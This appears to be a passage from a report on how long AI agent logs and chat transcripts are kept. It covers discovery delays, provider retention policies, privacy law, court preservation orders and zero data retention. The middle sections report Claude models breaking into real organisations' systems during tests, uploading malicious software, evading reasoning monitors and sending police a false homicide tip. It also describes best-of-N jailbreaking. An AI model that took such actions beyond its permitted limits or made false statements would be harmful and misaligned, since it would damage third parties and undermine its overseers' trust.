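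Much of an agent's log is repetition. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent read a 2 KB status file 200 times, and the LangGraph framework left 323 MB on disk. Storing repeated text only once made the logs of seven frameworks 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. The restored logs passed all the researchers' checks and were as useful as the originals for rebuilding the conversation history. But most of the frameworks kept the system prompt in their code, not in the log, so an operator would have to save it separately. An investigator loses far less when duplicates are removed than when the log is sampled, so it makes sense to try removing duplicates first.

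## How long must records be kept to outlast the delay in discovery?

Removing duplicates makes logs cheaper to store, so an operator can afford to keep them longer. How long the operator needs to keep them depends mainly on how long people take to discover incidents.

Let R be the retention period, D the time from the first relevant event to discovery, and P the time it then takes to stop deletion. The record of that first event survives only if R > D + P.

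The first relevant event may come well before the harm. Suppose an attacker planted a false note in the agent's memory a week before the $480 refund, and the accountant notices the refund 60 days after it was made. D is then 67 days, not 60. If the shop keeps its logs for 70 days and stops deletion as soon as the accountant notices, it still has the logs of both sessions. But if staff need five days to find out who can change the setting, then on the third day the software deletes the log of the session in which the note was planted.

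The condition applies separately to every organisation that holds part of the record. P is often longer for outside organisations. The payment company, for example, has no reason to stop deleting records until someone tells it about the problem.

### A model of the delay

Nobody knows the delay D in advance, so an operator has to plan for a range of delays. In a simple model, delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, so a hidden incident has the same chance of being discovered each day, however long it has stayed hidden. If staff can stop deletion immediately on discovery, the share of incidents whose first record survives is 1 − e^(−R/90), where R is the retention period in days.

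| Retention period | Share preserved if deletion stops at once | Share preserved if stopping it takes five days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 24% |
| 90 days | 63% | 61% |
| 180 days | 86% | 86% |
| 365 days | 98% | 98% |

Each additional 62 days of retention halves the share of incidents whose records the shop loses. Preserving records of 95% of incidents takes about 270 days of retention, and preserving 99% takes about 414. A slow response matters most when retention is short, since a five-day delay takes up a sixth of a 30-day retention period.

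Both the mean and the shape of the distribution are assumptions, and the shape matters a lot. Suppose instead that half of all incidents are obvious and take an average of 10 days to discover, while the other half are subtle and take an average of 170 days. The overall mean is still 90 days. A 30-day period now preserves 56% of cases instead of 28%, but preserving 95% takes about 391 days instead of 270. An operator who knows only the average delay could choose a period that is much too short for subtle incidents.

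### Anthropic's searches of its old transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

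By July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each one, Claude's task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic sent its notices on July 27, so an organisation that Claude attacked in April would have needed at least 88 days of logs to investigate.

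The July search was incomplete. Anthropic had so many transcripts to search, and wanted to disclose so quickly, that it relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

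Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

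Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like. Claude did not review the other 472 million transcripts, so any incident without the signs that the first scan looked for would have been missed. The text of a transcript can also mislead the model that reads it. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the first three incidents, the monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs. Its reasoning led those monitors to treat the internet as simulated.

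The January transcript was stored for roughly seven months before anyone recognised what it contained. D therefore runs until someone recognises the incident, even if an earlier search missed the record. The transcript was still available because Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark tests. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, this one would have been gone by early March. A six-month retention period, the EU AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, would also have ended before August.

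The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. A smaller operator is likely to take longer to find such an incident, so it may need to keep records longer than Anthropic does, with less money to pay for it.

The transcripts were still useful after the first report. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because Claude had written that its surroundings were simulated. In September, after more detailed work, the company concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. As part of that work, it restarted the model from chosen points in the old transcripts and changed the evidence the model received. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully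 change what Mythos 5 did unless the evidence was unambiguous. Without the full transcripts, Anthropic could not have run these experiments and might have kept its first explanation.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

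Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The company told the police on October 7. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

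The police also needed a record that lasted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic's call, they found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If the site had emptied its spam after 30 days, Anthropic's log could still have shown what the model sent, but the police would have found it harder to establish that no detective had acted on it.

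The table gives the delays for the incidents with known dates. Where only the month is public, it shows the shortest and longest possible delays. The June date comes from a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into other organisations' systems | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
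| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days |
| Internal research model breaks into a company's application | June | July 24 | 24 to 53 days |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

With 30-day retention, Anthropic would have lost the records of at least three of these four incidents. With 180-day retention, it would have lost only those of the January incident. Four cases from one company can't show how discovery delays are distributed, and these are not a random sample. They also probably understate the usual delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

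An operator can also meet the retention condition by reducing D. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If such tools cut the mean delay in the exponential model from 90 days to 30, a 30-day retention period would preserve 63% of cases instead of 28%. Network logs might also have given an earlier warning, since a sealed test should not contact outside addresses. In its letter, Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

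Faster detection doesn't remove the need for long retention. When monitors miss an incident, people find it late, often by accident, and old logs are most useful in these cases.

### How long providers keep records

The periods below come from the providers' own pages. Each has exceptions, for example where the law requires a longer period.

| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, a consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
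| Anthropic, a consumer chat used for training with the user's permission | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Anthropic, inputs and outputs sent through its API | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, a session that its safety systems flag | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
| OpenAI, API logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, model responses stored through its Responses API | At least 30 days by default |
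| OpenAI, conversations stored through its API | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI, a ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu chat that someone deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |

A business's own software, such as the shop's agent, sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping this traffic, and OpenAI sets the same limit for its abuse logs. A business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can have most of this content deleted sooner, but since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models on every platform.

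"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, which protects the customer's privacy, but an investigator needs a minimum. A provider could delete a prompt after two days and still comply, so the shop can't count on finding it even within the first month. OpenAI's commitment to keep stored responses for "at least 30 days" is more useful, but that period also ends long before the accountant notices the refund.

Records of flagged sessions last much longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the classifier scores can outlast the text by five years. Someone investigating an incident after three years might therefore learn that a classifier flagged a session, and how strongly, but be unable to read what the user wrote. The longer period also helps only if a classifier flags the session. The refund request looked like an ordinary complaint about a kettle, so the provider would probably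 have deleted it on the normal schedule.

A log's name can also be misleading. OpenAI offers business customers "audit logs" of their API accounts, but these record administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, not prompts or answers. The shop could learn from them that someone created a new key in July, but not why the agent paid $480. OpenAI advises customers to export copies if they need these logs to meet their own retention rules.

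Agents also leave files on the computers where they run, as the frameworks in Yu and colleagues' tests did. A coding agent, for example, may keep its session history on a developer's laptop. The provider's retention periods do not apply to that copy, which can survive for years or disappear when someone reinstalls the software. A company that wants to use these histories as evidence should copy them to central storage on its own schedule.

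### What longer storage costs

Suppose a large operator runs 10 million agent tasks a day and each leaves 200 KB of records. That is 2 TB a day, or 366 TB over 183 days. At an illustrative price of $0.02 per GB per month, storing 183 days of records costs $7,320 a month, compared with $1,200 for 30 days. The extra five months cost $6,120 a month, or about $20 per million tasks.

The result depends heavily on the size of the records. In the system that Yu and colleagues measured, records averaged 56 MB per round of work, 280 times as much. At that size, the same operator would have to store about 102,000 TB, which would cost about $2 million a month. Removing duplicates would reduce the monthly cost to between about $63,000 and $427,000, if the logs shrank as much as those in their tests.

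Tiered storage can also save money. The operator keeps recent records in fast storage and moves older ones to cheaper storage, which is slower to read and often has a fee for each retrieval. If the first 30 days stay in fast storage and the other 153 move to a tier that costs a tenth as much, the monthly bill falls from $7,320 to $1,812.

The disadvantage of the cheaper tier is the cost of searching everything. At a retrieval fee of $0.02 per GB, reading all 306 TB once would cost $6,120, as much as storing it there for ten months. The operator can avoid most of this cost by keeping a small index in fast storage that records the time of each task, the tools it used and the addresses it contacted. If the index narrowed the search as much as Anthropic's first scan did, to 1.9% of transcripts, the operator would need to retrieve only about 6 TB, for roughly $117. An index works only for the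 features it includes, so the operator still has to keep the full text for questions nobody expected.

An operator can also set different retention periods for different kinds of action. The shop might keep full transcripts for a year if they include a payment and for 90 days if they contain only answers to questions about delivery. As with sampling, this is safer than relying on a monitor to flag the sessions that matter.

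### Extending the period when someone suspects an incident

When someone suspects an incident, the operator should stop deletion before working out which records matter. With a 70-day retention period, the log loses its oldest day of records for each day spent deciding, and those records may show the cause. It is easier to stop all deletion for a week and delete the irrelevant records later. To keep P short, the employee on duty should be able to stop deletion without waiting for a manager or a lawyer, and should have a list of the outside organisations to contact. Courts can also order a company to preserve records, but usually long after someone first suspects an incident.

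An extension of the retention period has to last as long as the investigation. Anthropic's first agreement with METR ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, so a new 30-day period would have expired about halfway through. The extension should also cover copies in cheaper storage, where a separate deletion rule may still apply.

Lengthening the retention period cannot restore records that have already expired. If the shop changes its setting from 30 days to 180 when the accountant calls, the log then still covers only the previous 30 days. It will take another 150 days to cover the full 180, although the written policy will show 180 days from the start. An auditor should therefore ask when the setting last changed and check the date of the oldest surviving record.

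## When do privacy law and the courts require chat logs to be deleted or kept?

Logs kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered late also hold months of private information about people who had nothing to do with those incidents. Privacy law pushes operators to delete this information early, but a company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant evidence, which can include the same chats.

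### What stored conversations reveal

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, login details, memories and payment information among the things that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users entrust to the company. An agent's log can contain even more, because it includes what the agent's tools returned. If an agent sorts someone's inbox, its log holds messages from people who never used the agent and don't know a copy exists.

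Stored logs can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone online could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys. People with access to logs may also read more than users expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action whose plaintiffs allege that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Police can also demand logs, and in October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.

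### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect this information for a stated purpose, limit it to what that purpose requires (minimisation), and keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation).

The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, tells organisations to justify how long they keep personal data and not to keep it indefinitely "just in case". France's regulator, the CNIL, gives specific periods for logs that record who viewed or changed personal data. In its 2021 recommendation on logging, it advises keeping them for six months to a year, and accepts up to three years in some cases. But these logs are much less revealing than chat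 transcripts, so an operator can't assume that the same periods are justified for transcripts.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when someone withdraws the consent on which the organisation relied. There are exceptions where the organisation needs the data to meet a duty under EU or member state law, such as a logging rule, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, but each exception covers only the data necessary for it. If the kettle customer asked the shop to erase everything during the dispute over the $480, the shop could keep the records of the refund but would probably have to delete an unrelated chat about a birthday present.

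The exception for legal claims is of little use before anyone suspects a problem. If the customer asks for erasure a month after the refund, and the accountant finds the error a month after that, the shop has no dispute to cite when the request arrives. It has a stronger case for refusing if it had already decided to keep payment sessions for a year to investigate errors and fraud, told customers so, and can show why it needs the full text. A shop that kept everything without stating a reason would have little basis for refusing.

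Article 18 of the GDPR also lets a person who needs their data for a legal claim ask an organisation to keep it when the organisation no longer needs it. The organisation must then store the data but may do little else with it.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In US law, a legal hold begins when a party knows, or should know, that evidence may matter in a lawsuit. If a party permanently loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

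The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it did so. In January 2024, the Times wrote to OpenAI about the company's duty to preserve outputs. In January 2025, the Times and other news publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve them, because the company was still deleting some conversations.

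Magistrate Judge Ona Wang initially refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had given figures suggesting that a significant number of chats had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 therefore required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

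OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others. Three days later, Wang's second *Order* (2025) repeated an example she had given in January, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

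Suppose, using invented numbers, that users delete 100 million out of a billion chats, and that an article is reproduced in one in 10,000 of the deleted chats but only one in a million of the rest. OpenAI would have kept 900 chats that reproduce an article and deleted 10,000. Even a perfect sample of the surviving chats would give a rate of one per million, when the true rate was almost 11 per million.

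The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that used the API without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with ZDR. The order therefore mainly affected individuals and smaller businesses.

OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and it argued that the order forced it to break this promise to people with no part in the case. In its objection to the district court, OpenAI (2025) called the order sweeping, unprecedented and unjustified by anything in the evidence. Wang responded at a hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. District Judge Sidney Stein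 upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference is enough to justify saving evidence, but it doesn't establish how many users delete chats for this reason.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve chat logs ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, many of them news sites, that the publishers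 had selected. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data and that it would not give the data to the Times.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. The sample was to come from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, with identifying details removed.

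OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It proposed to search the sample for text from the publishers' articles and turn over only the matches. In a brief to the district court, OpenAI (2025) argued that by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim. Almost all of the others would come from people with no connection to the dispute. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

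Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Chats that don't reproduce an article could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the data. Stein added that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that the company kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

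The courts had good reason to reject OpenAI's search as a substitute, because if the publishers received only the matches, they couldn't check what the search had missed. But Stein's point about ordinary retention should worry any operator that keeps chats without a clear need. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, similarly criticized OpenAI, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

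OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the end of fact-finding. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text.

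In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million in the sample, which it replaced with others (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of other logs, making them unsearchable.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers allege that it already had tools for finding their content, as well as a set of 78 million chats from which it had removed personal details by June 2023. This is their most important allegation for other operators because, if it is true, a much narrower hold might have been possible from the start, and OpenAI could have continued to delete most users'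 chats.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its August reply, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case".

In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is good evidence that exact copying was rare in the chats that survived, but it doesn't show how common copying was in chats that users had deleted. The publishers also dispute that the sample represents the surviving chats. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against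 New York Times* (2026) reports that at the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide parts of the case without a trial.

### Families who need the logs

For some families, a chat log is the main evidence of how someone died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said the family had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Both sides relied on the log, and excerpts could not settle their disagreement about context.

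Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI declined to hand over the complete history of her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025 after long conversations with the chatbot, some of which he had posted online. The estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Such a request affects the privacy of a dead user, the interests of his victim's family and the company's own legal position, and a company that is also the defendant is badly placed to decide it alone.

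Automatic deletion can harm the people it is meant to protect. If Adam had deleted his chats a few months before he died, his parents might have found nothing on his phone, and OpenAI would normally have deleted its copy too. A family that suspects a chatbot played a part in a death should write to the provider immediately and save any copies on the person's devices.

### When the company that holds the logs goes bankrupt

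Character.AI let people talk with invented characters for months. It stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Families sued the company, including the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024. His mother's complaint quoted his chats, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

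Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address privacy and child safety, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. On November 24, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their account of what was for sale: chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, linked to user profiles and IP addresses. The data also included risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged, so a buyer could have acquired records made for safety and used them for another purpose.

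The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the only bidder disclosed before the auction had existed for only a day when Character.AI chose it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can approve a sale that conflicts with a company's privacy policy, but only after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing has been held.

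In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This is better for children's privacy, but the excluded chats are also the ones that families and state investigators are most likely to need. Someone has to store them securely until those cases end, and a bankrupt company may soon have no staff or servers. A court could appoint an independent custodian, pay for the storage from the sale proceeds and set a date for deletion.

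### What removing identities achieves

Pseudonymisation means replacing names and account numbers with codes and separately storing the key that links the codes to people. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised records are still personal data for the organisation that holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the same records might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. De-identification also removes identifying details from the text itself, usually with redaction software. Data are anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in them.

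Conversations rarely meet that standard. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with each name replaced by a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people with her surname. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings by 500,000 Netflix customers and found that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of them, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

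Language models have made it easier to identify people from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit users, and it inferred traits such as location, income and sex with about 85% accuracy on its first guess. A few such traits together can narrow the search to one person. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on such attacks as a reason not to rely on pseudonymisation or aggregation alone. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on Wang's decision, calls the promised anonymity "nonsense".

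That claim is too strong for data under a protective order. AOL's file was open to anyone, whereas OpenAI's sample went to lawyers and experts whom the court could punish for misusing it. But the size of the sample is still a problem. If each of the 20 million chats contained five identifying details and the software caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 details would remain.

Removing more detail lowers the risk to users and raises the cost to an investigator.

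| Treatment of the log | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| One code per user, with the key kept separately | Follow a user across sessions, and identify them with permission | Little, unless someone loses the key |
| One code per user, with the key destroyed | Follow a user across sessions | The means to match a complaint to a session or warn a victim |
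| A new code for each chat | Read single chats | Causes that span sessions, such as a false note planted in an agent's memory |
| Names and web domains removed from the text | Follow the general course of a chat | Searches for those names, and evidence of whom an agent contacted |
| Only totals kept | Estimate rates | The cause of any particular incident |

Removing domains from chat logs can make them harder to audit. According to the publishers' motion, even the second version of the sample hid some of their names and web addresses, which hampered their searches. An investigator who searched such a file for a newspaper's address might find nothing and conclude that ChatGPT had never cited the newspaper.

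### When an operator can meet both duties

A selective hold works well when the operator can identify the relevant records from information already in the log. For the refund, the shop could preserve every session with that customer and every session that wrote to the agent's memory in the preceding weeks, and let unrelated chats expire. The hold on accounts linked to the listed domains works the same way. Short records of every action make such holds easier, because staff can use them to find the relevant sessions without reading everyone's conversations.

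If nobody yet knows which features matter, a broad hold may be unavoidable at first, but it should have a review date and a test for ending it. In her second order, Wang invited the parties to propose a way to check whether the deleted chats differed from the others. With the invented rates above, a random sample of 100,000 deleted chats would contain about 10 copied articles, compared with an expected 0.1 if deleted chats were like the rest. A small team could run this check under supervision. If it found no difference, most of the deleted chats could be erased. The court later ordered a sampling exercise, but its results are not public.

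Purpose limits and access controls reduce the harm while a hold lasts. The operator can store the held data separately, bar their use for training or marketing, and log each time someone opens them. These measures depend on the holder, just as Character.AI's promise depended on the company's finances, so a long hold should also specify who takes over the data if the company fails.

Some conflicts remain even with good controls. An investigator who needs to warn the victims of an attack has to know who they are, but de-identification removes that information. A US preservation order can also cover a European user who has asked for erasure. The GDPR's exception for legal duties applies to duties under EU or member state law, so a company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead and show that it needs that particular person's chats. That is hard to do for millions of people,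 which may be why the parties released European data when the general hold ended.

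## Can a provider detect misuse without keeping customers' data?

A provider that never stores a conversation can't leak it later or hand it to a court. Zero data retention (ZDR) gives businesses roughly this protection, which is why the preservation order against OpenAI did not affect customers who had it. But a provider that discards every conversation loses a way to catch people who misuse its models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began with opposite policies on this but ended the year with similar designs, in which the customer stores the record and the provider's software examines it.

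### What ZDR covers

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention (ZDR), which businesses must apply for and OpenAI must approve. Under ZDR, OpenAI promises not to store prompts and responses. Its staff cannot review a customer's content, and it does not train on that content unless the customer agrees. Automated systems still check each exchange for misuse.

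ZDR has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. Some features need storage to work. If the shop turned on ZDR but uploaded a spreadsheet of orders through the file feature, OpenAI could keep the spreadsheet until the shop deleted it. Temporary data can remain on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts, and data sent to an outside tool falls under that tool's retention policy. ZDR also covers only "customer content", which seems to let OpenAI keep a classifier's score after the text is gone.

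Under ZDR, the customer can still keep its own records. The shop could save every prompt on its own servers, and it has more reason to, since the provider will have no copy when the accountant calls.

Regulated businesses want ZDR partly because they have strict rules about who may see certain information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as examples. A bank that lets a new company store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that a provider's promise not to train on stored data does not protect the data from theft or court orders.

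### Misuse that single checks miss

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An employee who defends that software could ask either question, but together the questions may indicate a planned break-in.

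In another kind of attack, best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who tries 300 has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). If the provider discards each request after checking it, it cannot connect the successful request to the failed ones before it.

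Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests can look like an employee's until someone compares them with the account's normal activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

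These examples show that detecting misuse across requests requires some record of earlier requests, but not always their full text. A count of blocked requests per account would expose many best-of-N attacks. Connecting Houze's two questions requires the text, or at least a note of what each question was about.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for what it calls covered models. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version with more safeguards. Anthropic later added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a business with ZDR had to turn on retention in each workspace where it wanted to use covered models, but could keep ZDR with older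 models in its other workspaces. When businesses used the covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the data stayed with the cloud company.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires a longer period or its systems have flagged it, in which case its usual two-year limit applies.

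Anthropic's *Covered Models* calls the 30 days a minimum, which is better for investigators than the usual "up to 30 days". A 30-day minimum would still not have helped with the $480 refund, because the accountant found it after two months.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined because running its verified tests would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had expected resistance. It wrote in its August risk report, as quoted by Axios, that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

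Many customers accepted the case for monitoring but could not let Anthropic's staff review their data. The 30-day retention period is also open to question. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that this had to be 30 days. A patient attacker can also spread an attack over more time than any fixed retention period covers. For example, seven requests sent six days apart span 36 days, so a 30-day record never contains all of them.

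### Two designs that leave the content with the customer

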